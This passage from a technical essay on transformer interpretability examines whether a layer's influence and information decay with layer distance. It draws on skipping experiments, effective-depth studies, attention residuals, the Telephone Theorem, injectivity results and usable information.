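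In a second version, the team skipped a layer only up to some position in the text and measured the change at later positions. Layers in the second half then had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. Some decline is inevitable, because only attention in the layers above can carry a layer's output to other positions, and layers near the top have fewer layers above them. But Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, so a layer at the midpoint still has about 40 above it. The experiment also keeps the text fixed, whereas during generation the upper layers influence everything that follows by helping to determine the next token.

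The relative size and the direction of the layers' outputs also change near the middle, and the drop in size is sharpest for attention. With the logit lens, the KL divergence from the final prediction begins to fall there, and the top five tokens begin to match the final five. The logit lens could show this merely because the coordinates are changing, but the skipping experiments, which don't use a lens, also point to refinement in the upper half.

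The team found much the same pattern in the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 and a weaker one in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. In Qwen 3 32B, however, early layers made little use of what earlier layers had written at previous positions. Instead, a single layer around layer 40 of 64 collected most of the information from earlier positions, drawing on the outputs of many layers at once. An output from layer 5 would then have more influence around layer 40 than on nearby layers.

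Siji and colleagues found yet another pattern in protein models that don't work from left to right. Skipping a layer had little effect in two regions, one among the early layers and one among the late ones.

### Links between distant layers

To isolate direct influence, Csordás and colleagues subtracted layer $s$'s output from the input of one later layer $m$ at a time, so that layer $m$ computed $F_m(h_m - F_s(h_s))$. They left every other layer's input unchanged. In the Llama and Qwen models, the strongest effects were concentrated in a few layer pairs, and the two layers in a pair were not necessarily close together.

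Induction heads are a well-understood mechanism that can produce such links. They let a model continue a repeated phrase, as GPT-2 did when it predicted "plasma" after the second "when people say". At the first "plasma", an attention head in an earlier layer records that the previous token was "say". At the second "say", a head in a later layer attends to the position whose previous token was "say", which is the first "plasma", and copies that token. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) explains that this attention pattern can't arise in the first layer because it depends on the output of an earlier head. The two heads don't have to be in neighbouring layers, because the information about "say" can remain in the stream while many unrelated layers add their own outputs.

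Factual recall also seems to involve separate groups of layers. Liu and colleagues gave Pythia 12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and corrupted the embeddings of the landmark's name, so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle". They then restored one hidden state at a time, and the states that brought the answer back formed two groups. The model appears to combine the three tokens of the name and retrieve facts about the landmark in the earlier layers, then extract the city in the later ones. The effect fluctuated from layer to layer within each group, which suggests that several layers share the same job. Crossing from one group to the other may therefore matter more than the number of layers crossed.

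### Whether harder problems use more layers

If a model solved a problem step by step within a single pass, later steps would have to happen in later layers, and harder problems should use more layers. Csordás's team tested this with residual erasure, which replaces one token's hidden state at one layer with an average state. The effect on the answer shows whether later layers still depend on that token. In an arithmetic problem, all the tokens, including those needed only for the later steps, mattered until about the middle of Llama's layers and hardly at all afterwards. The result for a two-step factual question was less clear, but the second half of the layers again showed no sign of useful computation on the question.

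They also calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance for later positions:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}.$$

If three layers have importances of 3, 2 and 1, the score is 1.67. Reversing the importances raises it to 2.33. The score did not rise with the difficulty of problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH, or with the number of steps in factual questions from the MQuAKE benchmark. Each level of difficulty had 20 examples.

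In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) extended this work to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their "effective depth" is the layer at which a model seems to change from building features to refining its prediction, and is unrelated to the similarity measure of the same name used by Gahtan's team. They located this layer in three ways: where the average cosine between updates and the stream turns positive, where the logit lens's KL divergence from the output falls below half its maximum, and where the overlap between the lens's top five tokens and the model's final top five first exceeds 30 percent.

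They also tested versions of the models trained on long chains of reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1. The table shows effective depth on GSM8K as a share of all layers, with each base model followed by its reasoning version.

| Model size | Layers | Cosine | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.82 / 0.07 | 0.86 / 0.86 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.43 / 0.61 | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.93 |
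| 14B | 48 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.96 / 0.94 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.73 / 0.67 | 0.91 / 0.88 | 0.94 / 0.92 |

Training on long reasoning did not consistently increase effective depth, and effective depth did not rise much from easy common-sense questions to competition mathematics. Hu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models do better because they write more tokens, not because they use greater effective depth for each token.

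These numbers don't establish where refinement begins, though. For the 14B base model, it begins 65 percent of the way up by one measure and 96 percent by another, a gap larger than most differences between models. The value of 0.07 for the 1.5B reasoning model is also hard to trust, since the same measure gives 0.75 on common-sense questions and 0.89 on competition problems. Hu's team acknowledges that the lens measures are somewhat unstable.

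A more controlled test found some evidence that models do adapt. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* gave models short stories about families and had them combine two to ten relationships to name another, such as "grandson". Every answer was a single token, so the model had to work it out within one pass. In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the logit lens began to show correct answers several layers earlier for short chains of relationships than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference.

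The same team also changed one relationship in a story and restored individual hidden states from the original version to trace where the information went. With longer chains, information about that relationship generally began to spread to other tokens at an earlier layer. So the model may adapt to longer chains partly by starting earlier, not only by finishing later, and an average layer number could hide this. This experiment used at most 30 stories per setting and only cases where the change altered the model's prediction.

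Training also affects how many layers a model uses. When the team retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories, the models used many more layers for harder problems, but they lost their general language ability and did worse on chains longer than those in training. Csordás's team found only a marginal change after retraining Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic, but the small transformers it trained from scratch used more of their layers when they had to predict only the answers and not the questions. Language models may therefore devote so many layers to refinement partly because they have to predict ordinary text.

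Transformers can learn to use their layers in sequence. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) shows that depth helps when one layer's result changes what the next layer should search for. Deep transformers trained on such tasks learned to search step by step, and altering their intermediate representations changed what later layers searched for.

### The same computation at different depths

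How far a layer's output reaches may also depend on how many layers the model has. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps between two Qwen models, with 28 and 48 layers, and the maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth. If the larger model used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, maps from the smaller model should have predicted some of the larger model's layers poorly. The experiment covers only one pair of models.

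*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) found the same stretching in small transformers trained on identical artificial data. In deeper models, the pattern of similarity across the stack kept its shape but spread over more layers, provided that the model had enough layers for the task. If influence stretches in the same way, an output that reaches 10 layers in a 28-layer model would reach about 17 in a 48-layer one, so a decay rate per layer measured in one model would not apply to the other.

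Extra layers are still useful. Csordás's team found that depth predicted benchmark scores across 132 models, even after they controlled for width. Liu and colleagues fitted the losses of about 200 models and found that the part due to limited depth falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, with an exponent of $1.2 \pm 0.3$. Averaging independent errors would produce this. If each of $L$ layers contributes a random error of size $1/L$, the total error is about $1/\sqrt{L}$, and the loss is proportional to its square, $1/L$. In small networks that learned to follow a smooth path in many steps, the loss fell much faster, roughly as $1/L^3$. Liu's team can't rule out other explanations for the exponent. But if a group of layers works mainly by averaging, the distance between two layers in the group should barely affect how much they influence each other.

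### Models that choose which layers to read

In the plain residual stream, we have to infer which earlier outputs a layer uses. *Attention Residuals* makes part of this visible, because each sublayer $m$ reads a weighted mixture of the embedding $v_0$ and the earlier outputs $v_i$:

$$x_m = \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \alpha_{i\to m}\, v_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_{i \to m} = 1.$$

The model computes the weights $\alpha_{i\to m}$ separately for each token. To save memory, large models usually apply them to blocks of layers. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a block covers four transformer layers, and outputs within it add up as in an ordinary stream.

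These weights are uneven across depth. *All Routes Lead to Collapse* (2026) found that the largest weight in a 0.6-billion-parameter model of this type averaged 0.64, compared with 0.25 for an even split. Much of the weight went to the current block, and later sublayers also kept giving weight to the embedding. Suppressing the current block shifted weight to the embedding instead of spreading it out.

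However, a large weight doesn't prove a large influence. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) removed one kind of source at a time from a model of the same size, with 28 layers in eight blocks. The model had to look up a value in a short list and choose it from four options. The table shows how much each removal lowered the log-probability of the correct answer.

| Removed source | Drop in log-probability | Accuracy |
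|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 54% |
| Embedding | 7.25 | 24% |
| Current block | 4.18 | 33% |
| Older blocks | 1.80 | 47% |
| Most recent completed block | 0.08 | 55% |

The most recent completed block received about 9 percent of the weight but had no detectable effect, while older blocks did have an effect. Influence in this model therefore doesn't fall steadily with distance. The embedding's large effect came entirely from MLPs in the lowest third of the stack, which are close to the embedding, so it isn't evidence of long reach. The long links ran from older blocks to attention in the top third.

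These results come from one model on a simple artificial task. Removing a source shifts its weight to the other sources, which may carry the same information. We also can't infer from these results what an ordinary transformer does, because this model learned its weights over earlier layers during training.

### What a decay law would have to include

In Llama 3.1 70B, lower layers strongly affect later ones, while upper layers barely affect one another. This rules out the simplest law, in which influence depends only on separation, $I(l, m) = f(m-l)$. Under that law, any two layers ten apart would have the same influence on each other, wherever they were.

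A more flexible law gives each layer its own properties:

$$I(l, m) = w_l\, r_m \prod_{j=l+1}^{m-1} \lambda_j .$$

Here $w_l$ is how strongly layer $l$ writes, $r_m$ is how sensitive layer $m$ is to its input, and $\lambda_j$ is the fraction of the effect that survives layer $j$. The natural distance between two layers is then the sum of $-\ln\lambda_j$ over the layers between them. It is proportional to the number of those layers only if every $\lambda_j$ is the same.

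*Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar product of factors into a model. The network stores earlier outputs in a memory with a learned forgetting factor for each layer, and multiplies these factors to set how much weight an old output keeps. It predicted text better than three other designs, including the ordinary residual stream, at 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters. This shows that forgetting at different rates can work well, but not that ordinary transformers forget this way.

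Such a law is hard to measure in an ordinary transformer because differences between layers can produce the same numbers as decay with distance. Suppose influence halves with each layer, so that layer 1 affects layers 2, 3 and 4 by 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, layer 2 affects layers 3 and 4 by 1/2 and 1/4, and layer 3 affects layer 4 by 1/2. We get the same numbers without decay if layers 1, 2 and 3 write with strengths 1, 2 and 4, layers 2, 3 and 4 have sensitivities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and each effect is strength times sensitivity. The growing residual stream produces this kind of pattern, because later layers write larger outputs and respond less to a disturbance of a given size.

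A researcher can separate the two explanations by adding a disturbance of the same relative size at each layer $l$ instead of skipping the layer. The researcher then compares the effect on layer $m$ with the effect of a similar disturbance added directly to $m$'s input. Dividing the first effect by the second cancels $m$'s sensitivity and leaves the fraction of the disturbance from $l$ that remains at $m$.

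No smooth function of the distance between layers would describe an induction head, which may depend strongly on one distant layer's output and little on most of the layers in between. Such links appear on only some tokens, so the average effect over ordinary text could decline steadily with distance even if the largest effects on individual tokens did not.

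## Does information decay from layer to layer?

A layer's output can affect later layers less and less while every detail of it remains in the residual stream. Some theories of abstraction depend on information, rather than influence, fading with distance. The best known comes from John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, whose central theorem describes information passing through a long series of stages. In exact arithmetic, a transformer's layers lose essentially no information about the text, even though they resemble such a series. The amount of information a simple decoder can extract does change with depth, and it can rise or fall.

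### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's blog post *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) compares the physical world to the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. The words soon get garbled, but the length of the message may survive because each player passes it on fairly reliably. In a box of gas, collisions likewise scramble the motion of individual molecules, while the total energy, number of molecules and volume stay the same, and physicists use these quantities to describe the gas. Wentworth believes that most human abstractions are such summaries of the information that is still relevant far away.

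The theorem is about a Markov chain $M_0 \to M_1 \to M_2 \to \dots$, a series in which each message depends on the earlier ones only through the message just before it. Mutual information, $I(M_0; M_n)$, is the amount by which knowing $M_n$ reduces uncertainty about the original message. Since $M_{n+1}$ has no access to $M_0$ except through $M_n$, it can't contain more information about it:

$$I(M_0; M_{n+1}) \le I(M_0; M_n).$$

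By the data processing inequality, the mutual information between the input and each successive layer's output can't increase. It also can't fall below zero, so it must level off, and near its limit each step loses almost nothing. Any information that survives a very long chain must therefore pass through the later steps almost perfectly.

Suppose the message is one random bit, and each step flips it with probability 0.05. If we score the two values as +1 and −1, the correlation with the original is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 after one step and $0.9^n$ after $n$ steps. After 32 steps it is about 0.03, and the mutual information has fallen from 1 bit to less than 0.001 bits. If the message also contains a second bit that every step copies perfectly, the total falls from 2 bits towards 1, because only the second bit survives.

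The theorem also describes what carries the surviving information. There are functions $f_n$ such that, in the limit,

$$f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}),$$

and $f_n(M_n)$ contains everything that $M_n$ reveals about $M_0$. Wentworth calls such an equality a deterministic constraint. In *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, Leon Lang chooses $f_n(M_n) = P(M_0 \mid M_n)$, the probabilities of the possible original messages given the current one. For variables with finitely many values, Lang proves that a step loses no information about $M_0$ exactly when such a constraint holds.

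The constraint doesn't have to hold exactly at any finite step. In one of Wentworth's examples, someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of a first piece, throws the first away, and repeats this with each new piece. Every cut adds a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. After 25 rounds, the error in a single string has a standard deviation of $5\sigma$, but the error in the average of all the strings is less than $\sigma$. So many imperfect copies can together preserve information that a single line of copies would lose.

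### Objections to the theorem

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Lang called the mathematics close to tautological, though still interesting. By definition, $P(M_0 \mid M_n)$ contains everything $M_n$ reveals about $M_0$, and a quantity that only falls but can't go below zero must level off. In *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis Project Update* (2021), Wentworth's case for the theorem is mainly practical. Finding a deterministic constraint means solving equations, which is much easier than computing the probabilities of many variables at once.

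That advantage depends on the constraints being simpler than the messages. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, proves the theorem in full and criticises the wider theory. Its appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, points out that the theorem puts no limit on the size of the summary and applies even to a chain that preserves everything, where the "summary" can be the entire original message.

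Lang's other objection is about which end of the chain varies. The theorem fixes $M_0$ and concerns how well we can reconstruct it from later messages. An abstraction is supposed to work in the opposite direction, summarizing something nearby to help predict many distant things. Mutual information is the same in both directions, but the best summary may depend on the direction.

In a single chain, if two values of $M_0$ lead to the same probabilities for $M_n$, they also lead to the same probabilities for every later message, so the set of differences in $M_0$ that matter can never grow. But the noisy bit's starting value still shifts the probabilities very slightly after any finite number of steps, so an exact summary must include it even when it is practically useless.

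Distant things also lie in many directions, not just along one chain. In a simulated network of 50,000 linearly related variables, Wentworth found that about three numbers captured what one group of variables revealed about a distant group. Two of the three were almost the same when Wentworth chose a different distant group. This supports the idea for one kind of system. In the later post *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth generalizes the approach by looking for information that appears in many places at once, so no single receiver has a special role. According to Chan, Lang and Jenner, Wentworth told them that the proof sketch for that post's first theorem is incorrect and that the theorem might be wrong.

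### What "far away" means

Wentworth finds a chain in the physical world by using Markov blankets, which are boundaries that all influence between the inside and the outside must pass through. For example, a toaster is surrounded by shells of air, one inside the next. The toaster's temperature can affect a distant thermometer only through every shell in between, so the shells correspond to the players in the game.

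In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Wentworth said that blankets usually follow space and time but could also be more abstract. The host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that the blankets could be closely or loosely packed, so counting them doesn't tell us how far apart two things are. Wentworth agreed that the theorem only describes what happens in the limit of going far away, not distance itself.

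The same problem arises in a transformer. We could draw a boundary after every layer, after each attention or MLP part, or after every fourth layer. A 32-layer model would then have 32, 64 or 8 steps. The theorem would apply to all three divisions, so it gives no reason to treat one layer as one unit of distance.

Which information survives also depends on the direction it travels. Filan imagined a house with one antenna transmitting *The Simpsons* and another, pointing elsewhere, transmitting the heart rates of the people inside. Wentworth accepted that blankets drawn in different directions would pick out different information. In a transformer, information travels up through the layers and also along the text, and what survives in one direction may not survive in the other.

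Chan, Lang and Jenner raise the related problem that whether variables share information can depend on how we describe the system. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line, so that the position of one tells us something about the position of the other. If we instead describe the system by the particles' centre of mass and the distance between them, these two variables may have no information in common. Wentworth replied that the local structure of physics provides a preferred way to divide up the world. A transformer's architecture likewise provides a division into layers and token positions, but we can still draw boundaries after different numbers of layers.

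Wentworth does not seem to have proposed layer separation as the distance. He came closest when discussing the simulated network, where he said that one could in principle apply the same method to a machine-learning model with a large and deep computation by comparing groups of variables far apart in it, provided that linear approximations worked well. More recently, *The Plan − 2024 Update* says that the work is about the patterns in the environment that networks learn, not the networks' internals. The theory of natural abstractions could therefore be right even if layer separation is useless as a distance.

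### Which parts of a transformer form a chain

Write $H_l$ for the hidden states at all token positions after $l$ layers. Each layer computes $H_{l+1}$ from $H_l$ and its fixed weights, using nothing else, so

$$\text{text} \to H_0 \to H_1 \to \dots \to H_L$$

is a Markov chain. The data processing inequality applies, and no layer can increase the total information about the text.

The states at a single position don't form a Markov chain from layer to layer, because attention brings in information from other positions. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", the state at "Jordan" initially contains only that token and perhaps its position. After an attention layer, it may also contain "Michael". That position then has more information about the first name, although the states as a whole already contained it. Most lens and similarity studies look at one position at a time, so the data processing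 inequality doesn't constrain their results.

The separate layer outputs, $F_0(h_0), F_1(h_1), \dots$, don't form a Markov chain either. Suppose one layer writes a random bit into the residual stream, the next layer's output doesn't depend on that bit, and the layer after that writes a copy of it. The first and second outputs share no information, but the first and third share one bit. This can't happen in a Markov chain, but it can happen here because the residual stream carries the bit past the middle layer.

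In models that use Attention Residuals, each layer can read the embedding and earlier outputs separately. A boundary between two layers must then include everything that later layers can still read. That always includes the embedding, so no information about the text can disappear, however many layers the model has.

The chain also assumes the text is fixed. During generation, a result from the last layer can affect the first layer at the next position, so depth no longer gives the order of the whole computation.

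### Whether a layer can lose information

Unlike the players in a telephone game, a trained transformer's layers normally add no noise, so the same input always gives the same output. A layer can therefore lose information only by giving two different inputs the same output. For example, if a model reads one of four equally likely texts, and each text would produce a different state after some layer, that state contains 2 bits about which text the model read, even if the four possible states are extremely close together. If two of the four states become identical, 1.5 bits remain.

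*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) concludes that transformers aren't invertible in the strict mathematical sense, but that language models are invertible for a restricted set of inputs. Many parts of a transformer can give the same output for different inputs. Normalisation, for example, turns (3, 4) and (30, 40) into the same vector. However, the additive residual stream helps to keep different inputs apart.

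Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that merging almost never happens. A function is injective if it never gives two inputs the same output. Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers under these conditions:

- The vocabulary and the maximum length of the text are finite.
- Every component is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. Common activation functions such as GELU have this property, and so does normalisation if it adds a small positive constant before dividing.
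- The initial weights come from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

With probability 1, any two different texts then produce different final hidden states at their last token.

The proof considers two texts, $s$ and $s'$, and the squared distance between their final states as a function of the weights $\theta$:

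$$d(\theta) = \|r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\|^2 .$$

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, and a random draw from a continuous distribution lands in such a set with probability 0. Similarly, a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere has finitely many roots, and a randomly chosen real number almost certainly isn't one of them. So it is enough to find one choice of weights that separates the two texts. If the texts differ in their last token, for example, the weights can preserve that token's embedding.

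Training could in principle move the weights into the exceptional set. The team shows that a step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of possible weights but can't squash a region of positive volume into a set of measure zero. The theorem also covers training on small batches, but as stated it doesn't cover the more elaborate methods, such as Adam, that developers usually use to train language models.

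The result extends to every layer. If two texts had the same $H_l$ at some layer, the remaining layers would give them the same final state, which the theorem rules out. So if $X$ is the text and $\mathcal{H}(X)$ is its entropy (the uncertainty about which text it is), then

$$I(X; H_l) = I(H_l; H_m) = \mathcal{H}(X)$$

for all layers $l$ and $m$. Mutual information is the same between neighbouring layers as between the first and the last, so there is no decay with separation. The conditional distribution $P(X \mid H_l)$ also gives the actual text a probability of 1. At every layer, the summary that the Telephone Theorem picks out is the whole text, which is not an abstraction at all.

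Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for merged states in trained models. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions, which they defined as distances below $10^{-6}$. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through the layers and 0.620 after the last layer. Some of this increase must come from the growth of the residual stream. Attention probably contributes too, because two texts that end in the same token start with nearly the same state at that position, and attention then adds information about the earlier tokens that makes the states easier to tell apart.

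They also recovered texts from hidden states. Their algorithm works from left to right, trying possible tokens until one reproduces the observed state at that position. In the smallest GPT-2 model, it recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds. But the algorithm needs the state at every position. Recovering the text from the last state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method for future work.

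### What finite precision changes

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. A common 16-bit format, bfloat16, stores only two or three significant digits. Suppose two texts produce the values 0.500 and 0.504 in one dimension of the stream, and a layer adds 100 to both. Near 100 the format has steps of 0.5, so both sums become 100.5. If a later layer subtracts 100, both values become 0.5 and the original difference is lost.

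Some token sequences must produce the same hidden state at their last position. In Llama 3.1 8B, that state has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so it takes about 17 bits to specify an arbitrary token. There are therefore more possible sequences of 3,900 tokens than possible states, and the model accepts texts more than 30 times that long. Nearly all sequences of that length are gibberish, however, so real texts could still all have different states. The limit also doesn't apply to the states at all positions together, because every extra token adds another 65,536 bits.

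Nikolaou's team found no collisions after rounding the weights of several models to 8 or 4 bits. This is reassuring for compressed models, but rounding the weights mainly produces a slightly different network. To measure how much information rounding loses from layer to layer, researchers would have to round the hidden states themselves and count how many become identical.

Rounding can also erase very small differences. Suppose every layer halved the difference between two states. After 32 layers, a difference of 1 would have shrunk to about 0.0000000002. In exact arithmetic the states would still be distinct, so no mutual information would be lost. In practice, rounding would probably merge them. Wentworth describes a similar problem in chaotic systems, which can also be deterministic. Their large-scale behaviour depends over time on ever later decimal places of the starting conditions,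 so eventually no realistic measurement is precise enough to predict it.

### A limit that no stack reaches

The Telephone Theorem describes what happens as the number of steps goes to infinity, but most transformers have fewer than 130 layers. *A rough and incomplete review* (2023) objects that the theorem covers only the infinite case, and that its result there is not the limit of any sensible result about finite cases. Chan, Lang and Jenner object similarly, using the example of a rotating gear. The gear's speed is relevant a few feet away but not in another galaxy, so a theory that keeps only the information that survives at infinite distance would discard a good abstraction.

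The layers can't lose more information in total than the text originally contained. If a text contains 100 bits and the model has 32 layers, at most ten layers can lose 10 bits or more each. But we can't tell from this limit which layers those are, or whether the losses depend on the distance between layers.

How much information survives 32 steps depends on how much is lost at each one. After 32 steps, the noisy bit's correlation with the original is 0.03 if the flip probability is 0.05 per step, but 0.94 if it is 0.001. The theorem doesn't specify this rate, so even a noisy transformer could have too few layers for the limit to matter.

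Wentworth agreed with this criticism. According to the 2024 update, natural latents, a later version of the theory, basically solved the problem of handling approximations. That may make the theory apply to finite systems, but it doesn't make information about the input decay in a stack that preserves all of it.

### Information that a decoder can use

Mutual information doesn't measure how hard information is to extract. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a one-way permutation, a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The mutual information between its input and output is still as high as it can be, because the output determines the input. Wentworth makes a related point in the AXRP interview, that a system could encrypt everything it receives, look like noise in the middle, decrypt everything at the end, and still behave optimally. The rotated version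 of GPT-2 is a milder example, since its information is intact but the plain logit lens can't decode it.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu and colleagues, 2020) measures what a limited observer can extract. We first choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed decoders, such as all linear classifiers. For each decoder $f$, let $f[X](Y)$ be the probability it gives to the correct value of $Y$ after seeing $X$, and let $f[\varnothing](Y)$ be the probability it gives without seeing $X$. The usable information is the improvement in the best achievable average log loss:

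$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = \min_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\big] - \min_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big].$$

(Strictly, each minimum is the lowest value that decoders can approach.) If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible decoder, this is ordinary mutual information.

Usable information can increase with processing, which violates the data processing inequality. An encrypted message contains little usable information for someone who can't break the code, and decrypting it creates more. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such a transformation only makes existing information easier to use. A transformer layer can also make information easier to use without adding any.

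Suppose a hidden state contains two independent random bits, $a$ and $b$, and we want to know whether they differ. The information a linear classifier can use to answer this is 0 bits. If an MLP then adds the product $ab$ to the hidden state, a linear classifier can get every answer right, because $a + b - 2ab$ is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they don't. The usable information is now 1 bit. If a later layer removes the product, the usable information falls back to 0 bits, although the mutual information is 1 bit throughout.

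Results from the tuned lens fit this definition closely if the translators are the allowed decoders and $Y$ is a token drawn from the model's final distribution. Usable information about $Y$ is then a constant minus the average KL divergence that the translators are trained to minimise, so it rises by one bit when the divergence falls by one bit between two layers. Belrose's smooth curves can therefore show information about the output becoming easier to use with depth. But the lens reads one position at a time, so some of the rise may come from attention bringing in new information from other positions.

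Usable information can also fall with depth. Lad's linear classifiers distinguished the meanings of words such as "bank" best near the middle of the stack and less well in later layers. The later layers may have turned the meaning into a prediction, making it harder to extract by itself.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a pointwise version of usable information, which compares the probability of the correct answer with and without the input for a single example. If a decoder gives the correct answer, "coffee", a probability of 2 percent without the hidden state and 50 percent with it, the value is $\log_2 25$, or about 4.6 bits. If the probability drops to 1 percent with the hidden state, the value is −1 bit, which means the state made the prediction worse. Plotting these values layer by layer would show jumps in individual predictions that averaging can hide.

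To test layer separation, researchers could measure the usable information that each layer contains about an earlier one, $I_{\mathcal{V}}(H_m \to H_l)$. Unlike mutual information, this could fall as the layers get further apart. However, the measure isn't symmetric, and it depends on which decoders are allowed. In the example where every layer adds a perpendicular update in new dimensions, a linear decoder recovers the earlier state perfectly even though the cosine similarity falls exponentially.

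The argument behind the Telephone Theorem does not apply to usable information. Mutual information must level off because it can never rise from one layer to the next, whereas usable information can rise and fall repeatedly, as it would if successive layers kept adding and removing the product $ab$. A decline over ten layers would therefore not guarantee that the information stays hard to use in later layers.

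### Erasure, dilution and disuse

Researchers who say that an earlier layer's output fades may mean any of three things. Suppose an early layer records that a word is French by writing along a direction that no other layer uses.

A later layer erases the record of the language by writing the negative of this vector, which cancels it. The record disappears from that direction, although the model may have copied it elsewhere. In the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, many outputs point partly against the existing stream, which suggests some erasure. Even complete erasure of the record wouldn't reduce the mutual information between the text and the states if the states still determined the text, but a decoder would have to infer the language again.

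Diluted information stays unchanged in the residual stream but makes up a smaller share of it as the stream grows. A linear decoder can still read the information perfectly by giving its direction more weight, at least until rounding causes errors.

Information falls into disuse when it remains in the residual stream but later layers no longer respond to it. In Csordás's residual erasure tests, the tokens of an arithmetic problem had little effect on the answer after about the middle of Llama's layers, though their hidden states may still have contained the whole problem.

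| | Share of the stream | Linear decoder | Effect of altering the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Falls to about zero | Fails unless there is another copy | None, once the record has gone |
| Dilution | Shrinks as the stream grows | Works until rounding interferes | Weaker, unless later layers compensate |
| Disuse | Can stay the same | Works | None |

Only an intervention can show that later layers have stopped using an earlier layer's output, because a decoder may find the information whether or not the model uses it. But hiding old outputs to measure an effective layer horizon doesn't separate disuse from dilution. If hiding an output does little harm, later layers may have stopped using it, or it may have become too small to matter.

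Disuse is close to the intuition that a detail stops being relevant far away, if the distant variables are the outputs of later layers rather than the later stream. But those outputs don't form a Markov chain, so a detail that is irrelevant for many layers can still become relevant later. For example, the record that a word is French could go unread for 20 layers and then determine what the next layer writes.
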